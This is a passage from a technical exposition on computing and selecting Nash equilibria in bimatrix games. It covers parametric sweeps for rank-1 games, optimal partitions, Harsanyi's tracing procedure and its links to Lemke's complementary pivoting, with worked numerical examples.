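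| −1 to −1/2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | −λ − 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1/2 | (0, 1) | from (0, 1) to (1/2, 1/2) | −1/2 | −1 | none |
| −1/2 to 1/2 | (1/2 + λ, 1/2 − λ) | (1/2, 1/2) | −1/2 | 1/2 + 3λ | −1/4 |
| 1/2 | (1, 0) | from (1/2, 1/2) to (1, 0) | −1/2 | 2 | none |
| 1/2 to 2 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | λ − 1 | 2 | 2 |

At λ = −1, the modified payoffs of player 2 are [−2 1; −1 0], so column 2 is better in both rows. Player 1's best response is row 2, which gives x^T a = −1. This matches the assumed λ, so (row 2, column 2) is an equilibrium of the original game.

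At **λ = −1/2**, columns 1 and 2 become equally good replies to row 2, each with a payoff of −1/2. Player 2 can now shift probability to column 1, and row 2 remains a best response until y reaches (1/2, 1/2). None of these strategy pairs is an equilibrium of the original game, because x^T a is still −1.

From there, x moves from row 2 towards row 1. At **λ = −1/4** it reaches (1/4, 3/4), where x^T a = 2 · 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/4. This point is the mixed equilibrium.

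At λ = 1/2, the probability of row 2 has fallen to zero, and y moves to column 1. The last branch meets the condition at λ = 2, where the strategies are (row 1, column 1).

The equilibria of the original game are the points where the path crosses the plane x^T a = λ. This gives another proof that a rank-1 game has an equilibrium. The difference λ − x^T a is negative when λ is below the smallest entry of a and positive when λ is above the largest. The path is connected, so the difference is zero somewhere on it. In the example, the difference is λ + 1 on the first branch, −1/2 − 2λ on the middle one and λ − 2 on the last, so its sign changes from minus to plus at λ = −1, to minus at λ = −1/4 and to plus at λ = 2. In a nondegenerate game, the sign changes at every crossing, so the number of equilibria is odd.

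Neither program contains a, so all games with the same A and b share one path, and a only determines where the plane x^T a = λ cuts it. If a = (−1, 2) instead of (2, −1), player 2's matrix is B = [−2 1; 2 −3]. Player 1 still wants to match, but player 2 now wants to mismatch. On the outer branches, x^T a is 2 for λ ≤ −1/2 and −1 for λ ≥ 1/2, so it never equals λ. On the middle branch, x^T a = 1/2 − 3λ, which equals λ only at λ = 1/8. The game therefore has a single equilibrium, with x = (5/8, 3/8) and y = (1/2, 1/2).

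### Why the two sweeps meet equilibria at different moments

For the same game, a sweep over ξ = b^T y from −1 to 1 finds the equilibria at −1, 0 and 1. The mixed equilibrium is at ξ = 0, where y reaches a corner of Q and Theobald's algorithm has to change the basis. In the sweep over λ, the mixed equilibrium lies in the middle of a branch, where the basis does not change.

The two value functions explain the difference. As in the previous section, let G(ξ) be the smallest u that player 2 can reach with b^T y = ξ. To maximise λ(b^T y) − u, player 2 can first choose ξ and then take the smallest u for it, so

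φ(λ) = the maximum over ξ of λξ − G(ξ).

A kink of G is optimal for every λ from the slope of G on its left to the slope on its right, so it becomes a straight piece of φ. A straight piece of G is optimal only when λ equals its slope, so it becomes a breakpoint of φ. In the example, G(ξ) = (1 + |ξ|)/2 has slopes −1/2 and 1/2, which are the breakpoints of φ, and its kink at ξ = 0 becomes the flat piece between them.

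In a nondegenerate game, every equilibrium has y at a corner of Q. The sweep over ξ is at that corner for only a single value of ξ, while the sweep over λ stays there for a whole branch. An equilibrium cannot lie at a breakpoint of φ, because if x^T a = λ held there, every y on the edge would form an equilibrium with x, and a nondegenerate game has only finitely many equilibria.

The methods also differ in how they use the condition x^T a = λ. Theobald's program, with the players swapped, imposes it as a constraint. Player 1's half is then the program for v above with this equation added, because (B^T x)ⱼ = λbⱼ − (x^T A)ⱼ whenever x^T a = λ. With the equation, the full program has an optimum of zero only at equilibria. At λ = −1/2 in the main example, the equation forces x = (1/6, 5/6). Column 2 then gives player 2 a payoff of −1/3, the lowest v is −1/3, and the optimum is φ(−1/2) + 1/3 =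 −1/6, so some regret remains. Without the equation, the two halves are dual to each other and have the same value for every λ, and the equation becomes the test for an equilibrium.

### Several bases for one solution

Nemesch and colleagues prove that the basis must change at every breakpoint and that, because of degeneracy, it may also have to change elsewhere. For any number q, they construct a program whose optimal value is constant over the whole parameter range but that still needs at least q different bases.

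Adding a third row to the main example is enough to cause the problem. Suppose row 3 gives player 1 a payoff of 1/2 and player 2 a payoff of −1/2 in both columns. The game still has rank 1, with a = (2, −1, 0) and b = (1, −1). All three rows give player 1 an expected payoff of 1/2 against y = (1/2, 1/2), so y has two columns in its support but three best responses.

For λ between −1/2 and 1/2, player 2 is indifferent whenever x₁ − x₂ = 2λ. Many x satisfy this equation, and a simplex method reports one that uses at most two rows. A basis with rows 1 and 2 is optimal for λ from −1/2 to 1/2, one with rows 2 and 3 from −1/2 to 0, and one with rows 1 and 3 from 0 to 1/2. All three bases give the same y and lie on the same flat piece of φ, so φ has no breakpoint at λ = 0 even if the basis changes there.

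Commercial software has had the same problem. In *The Optimal Set and Optimal Partition Approach to Linear and Quadratic Programming*, Berkelaar, Roos and Terlaky (1996) gave five linear programming packages a small transportation problem with three suppliers and three customers. They asked how far each supply or demand could change without affecting the analysis. For one customer's demand of 3 units, the packages reported ranges of 2 to 7, 2 to 4, 2 to 5, 2 to 3 and 2 to 7. The correct range was 0 to 7, but each package had computed the range for whichever optimal basis it had found.

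In games, the choice of basis affects which equilibria a sweep finds. In the three-row game, a sweep that uses rows 1 and 2 on the middle branch finds x = (1/4, 3/4, 0) at λ = −1/4. A sweep that uses rows 2 and 3 and then rows 1 and 3 finds only x = (0, 0, 1), at λ = 0. Each of these strategies forms an equilibrium with y = (1/2, 1/2), as does every mixture of the two. The mixtures are x = (s, 3s, 1 − 4s) with s from 0 to 1/4, and they satisfy the condition at λ = −s.

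### Optimal partitions

Adler and Monteiro (1992), in *A geometric view of parametric linear programming*, describe solutions by the optimal partition, which is unique even when a linear program has many optimal bases. For a fixed λ, the partition divides the rows into two groups. A row is in the first group if it has positive probability in some optimal x, and in the second if it is strictly worse than the best rows against some optimal y. The columns are divided the same way, with x and y exchanged. No row or column can be in both groups, by complementary slackness, and Goldman and Tucker proved in 1956 that each is in at least one.

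Adler and Monteiro define an optimality interval as the set of λ values that share a partition, and show that each interval is either a single breakpoint or the open interval between two neighbouring breakpoints. In the three-row game, the partition is the same for all λ strictly between −1/2 and 1/2, with all rows and both columns in play, so the spurious change at λ = 0 disappears.

The method needs solutions that give positive probability to every row and column that has positive probability in some optimal solution. A simplex method stops at a corner of the feasible region, where some of these probabilities may be zero. Berkelaar and colleagues note that interior point methods, which approach the optimum through the inside of the region, produce the required solutions in the limit. Monteiro and Mehrotra (1996), in *A general parametric analysis approach and its implication to sensitivity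 analysis*, develop a geometric alternative to the approach that relies on such solutions.

Partitions let us describe the path in the same way for degenerate games, except that its pieces are now flat-sided sets of any dimension rather than line segments. If φ has K breakpoints, there are 2K + 1 pieces, one for each breakpoint and one for each interval between or beyond them. As λ increases, the set of optimal y stays constant between breakpoints. At a breakpoint it grows to include the old set, the next set and everything between them, and after the breakpoint it shrinks to the next set. Berkelaar and colleagues point out that no set recurs, because the slope b^T y increases at every breakpoint.

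Adsul and colleagues use this description to list all equilibria of any rank-1 game. They start at the smallest entry of a and repeat these steps until λ reaches the largest:

1. Among the optimal y at the current λ, find those with the largest b^T y. These are the optimal y on the next branch.
2. Set xᵢ = 0 for every row that some of these y make worse than the best rows, and require every column that some of these y use to pay player 2 exactly v.
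3. Maximise λ under these equations and the constraints on x and v. The result is the next breakpoint.
4. Check whether the branch, or the breakpoint at its end, contains an x with x^T a = λ.

The check is also a linear program. If x^T a is greater than λ at the current x, the program maximises λ − x^T a while keeping it at or below zero. The branch ahead contains an equilibrium exactly when the maximum is zero.

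A crossing can now be a set of equilibria. Each such set is a product S × T, where every x in S forms an equilibrium with every y in T. In the three-row game, S is the segment from (0, 0, 1) to (1/4, 3/4, 0) and T contains only (1/2, 1/2).

T is larger than a point if the crossing lies at a breakpoint. Take the path of the two-row example with a = (1/2, −1), which gives B = [−1/2 −1/2; −1 0]. At λ = 1/2, x = (1, 0) and x^T a = 1/2, so row 1 forms an equilibrium with every y on the edge from (1/2, 1/2) to (1, 0). The branches on either side also meet the condition, but only at λ = 1/2, where their equilibria are the two ends of this edge. Adsul and colleagues' rule omits these endpoint equilibria so that the list contains only the full set.

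### A parameter that turns back

Replacing ab^T with 1λb^T also works for games of higher rank. If B = C + ab^T, a strategy pair (x, y) with x^T a = λ is an equilibrium of (A, B) exactly when it is an equilibrium of (A, C + 1λb^T), by the same proof. If ab^T is one of r products that add up to A + B, the new game has the same equilibria as a game of rank r − 1. That game is zero-sum only when r = 1, and for larger r the path can have a different shape.

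Adsul and colleagues show this with A = [1 −1; 0 0] and C = [4 0; 0 0], together with a = (−3, 2) and b = (1, 0). The original game has B = [1 0; 2 0] and rank 2. In the family with parameter λ, player 1 has the matrix A and player 2 has

[4 + λ, 0; λ, 0].

Column 2 always pays player 2 nothing. Column 1 pays 4 + λ against row 1 and λ against row 2. Player 1 prefers row 1 against column 1 and row 2 against column 2. The family has three branches:

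- (row 1, column 1) is an equilibrium for every λ ≥ −4.
- (row 2, column 2) is an equilibrium for every λ ≤ 0.
- For λ between −4 and 0 there is also a mixed equilibrium, with x = (−λ/4, 1 + λ/4) and y = (1/2, 1/2).

All three branches exist for every λ strictly between −4 and 0, and the mixed branch joins one of the others at each end. At λ = −4, its x is row 1. Player 2 is indifferent against row 1, so y can vary continuously from (1/2, 1/2) to column 1. At λ = 0, its x is row 2, and y can vary continuously from (1/2, 1/2) to column 2.

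Starting from a large negative λ, the path follows (row 2, column 2) up to λ = 0. There y moves to (1/2, 1/2), and λ must then decrease to −4 for the path to continue, while x shifts from row 2 to row 1. Then y moves to column 1, and λ increases again without limit.

The original game has only one equilibrium, (row 1, column 1), at λ = −3. On the branch (row 2, column 2), x^T a is always 2, and λ never reaches 2 there. On the mixed branch, x^T a = 2 + 5λ/4, which equals λ only at λ = −8, outside the branch's range. A sweep that starts at λ = −3 with (row 2, column 2) and only increases λ can stay on that branch until λ = 0. It must then jump to (row 1, column 1), where x^T a = −3 is already below λ. The sweep misses the equilibrium because it was on the wrong branch at λ = −3. Bisection on λ can fail for the same reason.

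In a zero-sum family, the branches cannot coexist like this. For a fixed λ, each player has a convex set of optimal strategies, and the equilibria are all the pairs of optimal strategies, so they form a single connected set. If (row 1, column 1) and (row 2, column 2) were both equilibria of a zero-sum game, (row 1, column 2) would be one too. In the family above it is not, because player 1 earns −1 there and would switch to row 2 for 0.

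Nor can a zero-sum family (A, −A + 1λb^T) force λ to turn back. Let (y, u) be optimal for player 2's program at λ, and (y′, u′) at a larger value λ′. Each is at least as good as the other at its own parameter value:

λ(b^T y) − u ≥ λ(b^T y′) − u′ and λ′(b^T y′) − u′ ≥ λ′(b^T y) − u.

Adding the two inequalities gives (λ′ − λ)(b^T y′ − b^T y) ≥ 0, so b^T y cannot fall when λ rises. The family with three branches violates this, because there b^T y is the probability of column 1, which falls from 1 in the equilibrium (row 1, column 1) at λ = −3 to 0 in the equilibrium (row 2, column 2) at λ = −1.

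## How the tracing procedure turns beliefs into an equilibrium

The sweeps over ξ and λ list equilibria without ranking them, so two players who must choose at the same time may aim for different ones. In the main example, if player 1 aims for (row 1, column 1) and player 2 for (row 2, column 2), they end up in row 1 and column 2, with payoffs of 0 and −2. Nash's argument for equilibrium assumed that a theory of rational play makes one prediction, and that players who know the prediction have no reason to depart from it. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic equilibrium*, points out that this argument needs a theory that selects a single equilibrium when a game has several.

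Harsanyi proposed the tracing procedure in 1975 to turn players' initial beliefs into an equilibrium. He and Reinhard Selten later made it the core of *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988).

### Plans that contradict beliefs

Suppose player 2's prior, or initial estimate of what player 1 will do, is p = (1/10, 9/10), and player 1's prior about player 2 is q = (4/5, 1/5). In the main example, row 1 is better for player 1 when column 1 has a probability above 1/2, and column 1 is better for player 2 when row 1 has a probability above 1/4. The best responses to the priors are therefore row 1 and column 2. Each player now plans something that the other thought unlikely, since player 2 gave row 1 a probability of only 1/10 and player 1 gave column 2 only 1/5.

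Both players can work this out. If they drop their priors and respond to each other's plans instead, player 1 changes to row 2 and player 2 to column 1, which is another mismatch. A further round takes them back to row 1 and column 2, and so on forever. Harsanyi avoids this cycle by letting the plans enter the beliefs gradually. For each t from 0 to 1, he considers a game in which

- player 1 chooses a best response to (1 − t)q + ty, and
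- player 2 chooses a best response to (1 − t)p + tx.

x and y are the strategies that the players actually use in the game at t, so each must be a best response to a mixture that contains the other. At t = 0, the players respond only to their priors, so each solves a separate decision problem. At t = 1, the priors have no weight and the game is the original one. The linear tracing procedure starts at the equilibrium for t = 0, follows a connected path of equilibria of these games to t = 1, and selects the equilibrium it reaches there.

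Van Damme interprets t as the players' degree of confidence in the current strategies. Harsanyi (1987), *The tracing procedure*, is subtitled "A self-correcting reasoning procedure". On this reading, the path describes how two people might reason their way to an equilibrium before the game starts.

### Two priors and two outcomes

With the priors above, the path starts at (row 1, column 2). As t grows, player 1 assigns column 1 probability 4/5 · (1 − t), because player 2 is not playing it. This would fall to 1/2 at t = 3/8. Player 2 assigns row 1 probability (1 − t)/10 + t, which reaches 1/4 at t = 1/6, so player 2 switches first.

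At t = 1/6, player 2 is indifferent between the columns, so y can move from column 2 to column 1 while t stays fixed. Every pair (row 1, y) along the way is an equilibrium of the game at t = 1/6, because player 1's belief in column 1 only rises, from 2/3 to 5/6, and row 1 remains a best response. Once y reaches column 1, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's actual strategy as well as to the mixture, so the strategies stay the same up to t = 1. The procedure therefore selects (row 1, column 1), even though player 2 initially gave row 1 a probability of only 1/10.

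If player 1's prior is instead q = (11/20, 9/20) and p stays the same, the path starts at the same pair, but player 1's belief in column 1 falls to 1/2 as early as t = 1/11. Player 2 then assigns probability 2/11 to row 1, which is still below 1/4. Player 1 switches to row 2, again at constant t, and the path ends at (row 2, column 2).

The start is the same in both cases, and the outcome depends on who gives way first:

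| Prior q | Player 1 would switch at | Player 2 would switch at | Path leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4/5, 1/5) | 3/8 | 1/6 | (row 1, column 1) |
| (11/20, 9/20) | 1/11 | 1/6 | (row 2, column 2) |
| (3/5, 2/5) | 1/6 | 1/6 | all three equilibria |

The same comparison works for any pair of priors. Let p₁ be the prior probability of row 1 and q₁ that of column 1. If p₁ > 1/4 and q₁ > 1/2, the path starts at (row 1, column 1) and stays there. If p₁ < 1/4 and q₁ < 1/2, it starts at (row 2, column 2) and stays there. If p₁ < 1/4 and q₁ > 1/2, it ends at (row 1, column 1) when 2p₁ + 3q₁ > 2 and at (row 2, column 2) when 2p₁ + 3q₁ < 2. If p₁ > 1/4 and q₁ < 1/2, it starts at (row 2, column 1) and ends at (row 1, column 1) when 2p₁ + q₁ > 1 and at (row 2, column 2) when 2p₁ + q₁ < 1. If p₁ and q₁ are drawn uniformly from the unit square, the path ends at (row 1, column 1) with probability 19/24.

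Almost no priors lead to the mixed equilibrium here, but in other games it is the only possible end. *Homotopy methods to compute equilibria in game theory* (Herings and Peeters, 2006) works through a game with A = [2 1; 1 4] and B = [2 4; 4 0], whose only equilibrium has x = (2/3, 1/3) and y = (3/4, 1/4). With the prior p = (4/5, 1/5) and q = (2/5, 3/5), the path starts at (row 2, column 2). Player 2 switches to column 1 at t = 1/6. At t = 7/12, player 1 shifts towards row 1 until x = (4/7, 3/7), where player 2 is indifferent too. From then on, both players' beliefs equal the equilibrium strategies. The weight on the prior shrinks as t grows, so the strategies must change to keep these beliefs constant. The strategy x moves from (4/7, 3/7) to (2/3, 1/3), and y moves from column 1 to (3/4, 1/4).

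### When both players switch at once

With q = (3/5, 2/5), both players of the main example become indifferent at t = 1/6. Player 2 can then move to column 1 while player 1 keeps row 1, and the path goes on to (row 1, column 1). Alternatively, player 1 can move to row 2 while player 2 keeps column 2, which leads to (row 2, column 2). There is also a third way to continue. For every t above 1/6, there is a mixed equilibrium with

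x₁ = 1/10 + 3/(20t) and y₁ = 3/5 − 1/(10t),

where x₁ is the probability of row 1 and y₁ that of column 1. At t = 1/6 this is the pair (row 1, column 2), and at t = 1 it is the mixed equilibrium of the original game. The linear procedure gives no reason to prefer one of the three continuations.

When q = (4/5, 1/5), the two equilibria that the path misses are joined by a separate curve, which never meets the path that starts from the priors. One of them, (row 2, column 2), is an equilibrium of the game at t for all t from 3/8 to 1. If we follow it backwards from t = 1, player 1 becomes indifferent at t = 3/8. There x moves from row 2 to (1/2, 1/2) at constant t, and then t increases again along a branch of mixed equilibria that ends at the mixed equilibrium of the original game.

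As q₁ falls from 4/5 to 3/5, the lowest point of the curve moves from t = 3/8 down to t = 1/6, where it meets the path. When q₁ is below 3/5, the path from the priors instead leads to (row 2, column 2), and the separate curve joins (row 1, column 1) to the mixed equilibrium. The path splits only when the curve touches it. In the unit square of priors, this happens only on the two lines 2p₁ + 3q₁ = 2 and 2p₁ + q₁ = 1, which have no area.

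### Paths on which t decreases

In games with two rows and two columns, t does not decrease on the path from the priors, except in degenerate cases. It can in larger games. An example comes from von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman (2002), in *Computing normal form perfect equilibria for extensive two-person games*. Player 1 has three strategies, L, S and T. Player 2 makes two separate choices, one between a and b and one between c and d. The expected payoffs are as follows, where a subscript marks the probability of a strategy or choice:

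- Player 1 gets 3 + 8y_a from L, 12y_d from S and 6y_c from T.
- Player 2 gets 3x_L from a or 5x_S from b, plus 2x_S from c or x_T from d.

The prior about player 1 is 3/10 for L and 7/20 each for S and T. The prior about player 2 is 1/3 for a and 2/3 for b, and 1/3 for c and 2/3 for d. At t = 0, player 1 chooses S, which has a high payoff against d, and player 2 chooses b and c. Because player 2 is not playing d, the payoff from S falls as t grows, and at t = 7/16 it equals the payoff from L.

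Player 1 then shifts from S towards L at constant t until player 2 is indifferent between a and b. When player 2 starts to play a, L becomes better for player 1. For player 1 to remain indifferent, S must become better too, which requires a stronger belief in d. Only the prior puts weight on d, so the weight of the prior must increase and t must decrease. It falls from 7/16 to 17/77 (about 0.44 to 0.22), by which point player 1 no longer plays S. Player 2 then shifts fully to a at constant t, and t rises to 1 while the players stay at L, a and c.

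This stretch is hard to interpret as growing confidence, because the players return to priors that they had already partly discarded. The path is still a sound way to define an outcome, since it is connected and has one end at t = 1. But if t could only increase, the players would have to jump at t = 7/16 from a plan in which player 1 plays S to one in which player 1 plays L, and the path is meant to avoid such jumps.

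### Why a path always exists

Herings and van den Elzen (1998), in *Computation of the Nash Equilibrium Selected by the Tracing Procedure in N-Person Games*, call the tracing procedure feasible if at least one path of equilibria leads from t = 0 to t = 1, which is always the case, and well defined if there is exactly one such path.

The proof treats equilibria as fixed points. For given t, x and y, let H(t, x, y) be the set of all pairs of best responses to the two mixtures. An equilibrium of the game at t is a pair (x, y) that belongs to H(t, x, y). These sets are nonempty and convex, and when t, x and y converge, any limit of best responses is a best response at the limit. For maps with these properties, Mas-Colell proved in 1974 that the fixed points contain a connected set that reaches from t = 0 to t = 1. Browder had proved this in 1960 for ordinary continuous functions.

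Browder's theorem is easy to see when the strategy is a single number s between 0 and 1 and H is a continuous function. With t drawn horizontally and s vertically, the points (t, s) fill a square. On the bottom edge, H(t, s) cannot be smaller than s, and on the top edge it cannot be larger. If no connected set of fixed points joined the left edge to the right edge, we could draw a curve from the bottom to the top that avoids all fixed points. Along this curve, H(t, s) − s would go from positive to negative without being zero, which is impossible.

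Some connected sets are so irregular that no continuous path joins certain pairs of their points. Herings and van den Elzen rule this out by noting that polynomial equations and inequalities describe the equilibria, and that any two points in a connected set of this kind can be joined by a continuous path.

Harsanyi and Selten's proof of feasibility was indirect and relied on a second version of the procedure, which we describe below. Herings (2000), in *Two simple proofs of the feasibility of the linear tracing procedure*, gave the first direct proofs.

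While the supports stay the same, the equilibrium conditions have one more unknown than equations because t also varies, so the solutions normally form a curve. The curve ends when a strategy's probability reaches zero or an unused strategy becomes a best response. If only one such event happens at a time, exactly one other curve starts there, so a unique path leads from t = 0. The path cannot return to t = 0, where the best responses to the priors are the only equilibrium, and the number of possible supports is finite, so it must end at t = 1.

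Herings and Peeters state the result for all combinations of games and priors except a set of measure zero. In two-player games, pivoting steps can follow the path exactly.

### The logarithmic procedure

Harsanyi wanted a rule that gives one answer in every game, including those where the path splits. His logarithmic procedure adds a term to each player's payoff in the game at t. For player 1 of the main example, the term is

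ε(1 − t)α₁(ln x₁ + ln x₂),

where ε is a small positive number and α₁ is the largest difference that player 1's own choice can make to player 1's payoff. Player 2 has the corresponding term with α₂ and the probabilities of the columns. The logarithm tends to minus infinity as a probability approaches zero, so both players use all their strategies. The payoffs at t = 0 are now strictly concave and do not depend on the other player's strategy, which means that each player has exactly one best choice. The factor 1 − t makes the term vanish at t = 1. The procedure follows the equilibria from t = 0 to t = 1 for each ε, and then lets ε go to zero.

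We can use the third prior, q = (3/5, 2/5), to see how this breaks a tie. In the example, α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 3. Let u be the probability of row 2 and v the probability of column 1. These are the choices that the players avoid at the start. If we set the derivatives of the payoffs to zero and write h(z) = 1/z − 1/(1 − z), the equilibrium conditions are

1/5 − 6t/5 + 2tv = ε(1 − t)h(u),
1/5 − 6t/5 + (4/3)tu = ε(1 − t)h(v).

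At t = 0 both conditions are the same, so u = v. For ε = 1/100, both probabilities are about 0.05. For t > 0, u and v cannot be equal, because then the right-hand sides would be equal and the left-hand sides would not. Just after t = 0, the left-hand side of the first condition is larger. Since h is decreasing, u is then smaller than v. The path cannot cross the line u = v, so u remains smaller than v until t = 1. The three equilibria of the original game have (u, v) = (0, 1), (1, 0) and (3/4, 1/2). Only the first has u < v, so the logarithmic procedure selects (row 1, column 1).

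The weights α₁ and α₂ keep the outcome the same if we multiply all of one player's payoffs by a positive constant. If both weights were 1, player 2 would have more at stake than player 1 relative to the extra term and would stick more firmly to column 2. For small ε, player 1 would then give way first, and the path would end at (row 2, column 2) instead. In a tie, the selection therefore depends on a detail of the formula that has little to do with how players reason.

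Harsanyi claimed that the path can be followed to t = 1 for every ε and that its endpoints have a limit as ε goes to zero. Van Damme reports that Schanuel, Simon and Zame showed in 1991 that the equilibria need not continue as a single curve for every ε, and that there is no obvious reason for the limit to exist. They also repaired the construction so that, for all but finitely many values of ε, exactly one analytic curve passes through the starting point, and the endpoints of these curves converge as ε goes to zero.

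Schanuel and colleagues also proved that a path of equilibria of the linear procedure connects the limit to an equilibrium at t = 0. Both procedures therefore select the same equilibrium when the linear procedure has only one path from t = 0 to t = 1, so the logarithmic version makes a difference only for the exceptional priors.

### Where the priors come from

The tracing procedure turns priors into an equilibrium, but it does not supply the priors. Harsanyi proposed that the players calculate them from the payoffs. All players know the game and calculate in the same way, so they all have the same prior about any given player.

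Harsanyi and Selten's theory uses two such calculations. In the first, the prior gives equal probability to each strategy that remains after they simplify the game. In the main example, p = q = (1/2, 1/2). Player 2 chooses column 1, and player 1 is indifferent at t = 0 but strictly prefers row 1 as soon as t is positive, so the path leads to (row 1, column 1).

The second calculation compares two candidate equilibria. Suppose each player thinks the opponent will play their part of the first candidate with probability z and their part of the second with probability 1 − z. The opponent doesn't know this z and treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The prior probability of a strategy is the share of z values for which it is the best response. For the two pure equilibria of the main example, player 1 chooses row 1 if z > 1/2 and player 2 chooses column 1 if z > 1/4. The priors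 are therefore p = (1/2, 1/2) and q = (3/4, 1/4), and the path starts and ends at (row 1, column 1). In Harsanyi and Selten's terminology, (row 1, column 1) risk-dominates (row 2, column 2).

For games with two strategies per player and two strict equilibria, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone, so finding it does not require tracing a path. The products in the main example are 1 · 3 = 3 and 1 · 1 = 1. Van Damme reports that Harsanyi and Selten also derived this comparison from four axioms, one of which requires that the ranking depend only on the players' best responses.

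Equal probabilities depend on how we list the strategies. If we listed column 2 twice, it would get a total probability of 2/3. Harsanyi and Selten merge duplicate strategies before they trace. But before merging them, their theory adds small mistakes to the game and gives every listed strategy the same chance of being played by mistake. Van Damme shows with an example that duplicating a strategy can still change the selected equilibrium because of these mistakes.

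### Arguments about the selection

The outcome depends heavily on the priors, as Harsanyi himself noted, so any doubt about the priors is a doubt about the selection. Liu (2011), in *Robust Equilibria under Linear Tracing Procedure*, calls the set of priors that lead to an equilibrium its source set. He proves that every equilibrium belongs to its own source set, so players who already expect an equilibrium will keep expecting it. This is a sensible property, but it also means that the procedure alone excludes no equilibrium, and the rule for choosing the priors determines which one is selected.

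Liu also shows that source sets need not be convex. In the main example, the priors with (p₁, q₁) = (0, 7/10) and with (6/10, 0) both lead to (row 1, column 1). Their average, (3/10, 7/20), leads to (row 2, column 2), because player 2 switches columns at t = 1/6, before player 1 would switch rows at t = 3/13. Two advisers with different priors could thus recommend the same equilibrium, and a player who averaged their priors would arrive at the other one.

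Liu also raises a more basic objection, that players may lack the information to settle on one probability distribution. He proposes using sets of priors and asks which equilibria are robust to the choice of prior within a set. In the main example, if we know only that p₁ = 1/10 and that q₁ lies between 11/20 and 4/5, the linear procedure does not give a definite answer. A defender of Harsanyi could reply that the priors follow from the payoffs by a fixed rule and are not meant to summarise information, so there is nothing to be uncertain about. This reply works only if the players accept the rule, and the payoffs alone do not determine which rule to use, since Harsanyi and Selten give two ways of calculating priors.

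The theory also requires that the solution depend only on the mathematical structure of the game. Van Damme considers a game in which player 1 can either take a sure payoff or enter a second game, where each player prefers a different equilibrium. Entering makes sense only if player 1 expects to get their preferred equilibrium, so player 2 could take it as a signal of that expectation. In Harsanyi and Selten's theory, the solution of the second game is the mixed equilibrium however the players got there, and player 2 has to treat entering as a mistake. Van Damme regards both views as coherent, but they are incompatible.

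The procedure can also select an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another one. In van Damme's version of the stag hunt, two players each choose between a risky and a safe action. If both take the risk, they get 4 each, and if both play safe, they get 2 each. If only one plays safe, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. The risk is worth taking only if the other player takes it with a probability above 2/3. If the priors give both actions equal probability, both players choose the safe action at t = 0 and stay with it. Harsanyi and Selten accepted that rational players should coordinate on the better equilibrium in such a game, and gave this criterion priority over risk dominance. Van Damme does not find their arguments fully convincing.

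A model by Carlsson and van Damme, which uses neither tracing nor priors about strategies, gives some support for the safe choice. The safe action gives x if both players choose it and x + 1 if only one does, and each player observes x with a small error. A player who observes a very low x takes the risk, and one who observes a very high x plays safe, whatever the other does. Reasoning outwards from these clear cases leads players to a threshold, below which they take the risk and above which they play safe. A player at the threshold thinks the other is equally likely to take the risk or play safe, and is indifferent if 4/2 = 1/2 + x, or x = 3/2. The stag hunt above has x = 2, so both play safe, as risk dominance predicts. This agreement is evidence for the equilibrium that tracing selects in games with two strategies per player, but we can infer little from it about larger games, where the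 shape of the path matters more.

An equilibrium is perfect if its strategies are also best responses to some arbitrarily small random errors by the other players. Von Stengel and colleagues prove that in two-player games, the path ends at a perfect equilibrium if the priors give every strategy a positive probability. Just before t = 1, the remaining weight on the priors works like a small probability of error.

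Cao and Dang (2022) point out that with three or more players, the procedure can select an equilibrium that is not perfect. By definition, each player expects the opponents either all to follow their priors or all to follow their actual strategies. The "errors" of different opponents therefore occur together, whereas perfection requires them to be independent. Cao and Dang's variant mixes the prior and the actual strategy separately for each opponent and reaches a perfect equilibrium.

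If the tracing procedure is supposed to describe how players reason, they must be able to carry it out. Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2010) prove in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* that finding the equilibrium the procedure selects is PSPACE-complete, even for two players.

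## How tracing, Lemke–Howson and homotopy methods are related

For two players, the tracing path consists of straight pieces, and a computer can follow it exactly with the pivots of linear programming. Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson's 1964 algorithm, the classic method for finding one equilibrium of a bimatrix game, uses the same kind of pivot. Both methods add terms to the equilibrium conditions and then remove them gradually. Because they add different terms, they can end at different equilibria.

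### The equilibrium conditions as a complementarity problem

Let rᵢ = u − (Ay)ᵢ be how far row i falls short of player 1's best payoff u, and sⱼ = v − (B^T x)ⱼ how far column j falls short of player 2's best payoff v. At an equilibrium, x, y, r and s are all nonnegative, xᵢrᵢ = 0 for every row and yⱼsⱼ = 0 for every column. This is a linear complementarity problem, in which linear equations connect paired unknowns and at least one member of each pair must be zero.

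In the general form, we look for a vector z ≥ 0 such that w = c + Mz is also nonnegative and zᵢwᵢ = 0 for every i, where the matrix M and the vector c are given. If c has no negative entries, z = 0 is a solution. Otherwise, Lemke's algorithm of 1965 adds one more variable, z₀, and works with

w = c + Mz + dz₀,

where d is a fixed vector, in the simplest case a column of ones. If z₀ is large enough, z = 0 satisfies all the inequalities. The algorithm lowers z₀ until some wᵢ reaches zero. That wᵢ leaves the basis, its partner zᵢ enters, and complementary pivoting continues until z₀ is zero. The extra term has then vanished, and z solves the original problem.

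Lemke's algorithm can fail even with a single unknown. If w = −3 + 2z, the algorithm adds z₀ to the right-hand side, starts at z₀ = 3, and raises z while keeping w at zero. Then z₀ = 3 − 2z, which reaches zero at the solution z = 3/2. If w = −3 − z instead, z₀ = 3 + z grows without bound. This problem has no solution, but in larger problems the algorithm can follow such an unbounded ray even when a solution exists.

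### The tracing path as a sequence of pivots

Van den Elzen and Talman (1991) developed a pivoting method for bimatrix games that can start from any pair of mixed strategies (p, q). In *An algorithmic approach toward the tracing procedure for bi-matrix games*, van den Elzen and Talman (1999) showed that the method follows the linear tracing path with (p, q) as the prior. Von Stengel and colleagues then noticed that the method is Lemke's algorithm with a suitable choice of the covering vector d.

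To see why, let x′ = tx and y′ = ty be the players' strategies scaled down by the tracing parameter, and let z₀ = 1 − t be the weight of the prior. The conditions are

- x′₁ + … + x′ₘ + z₀ = 1 and y′₁ + … + y′ₙ + z₀ = 1,
- rᵢ = u − (Ay′)ᵢ − z₀(Aq)ᵢ ≥ 0 for every row i,
- sⱼ = v − (B^T x′)ⱼ − z₀(B^T p)ⱼ ≥ 0 for every column j,
- x′ᵢrᵢ = 0 and y′ⱼsⱼ = 0.

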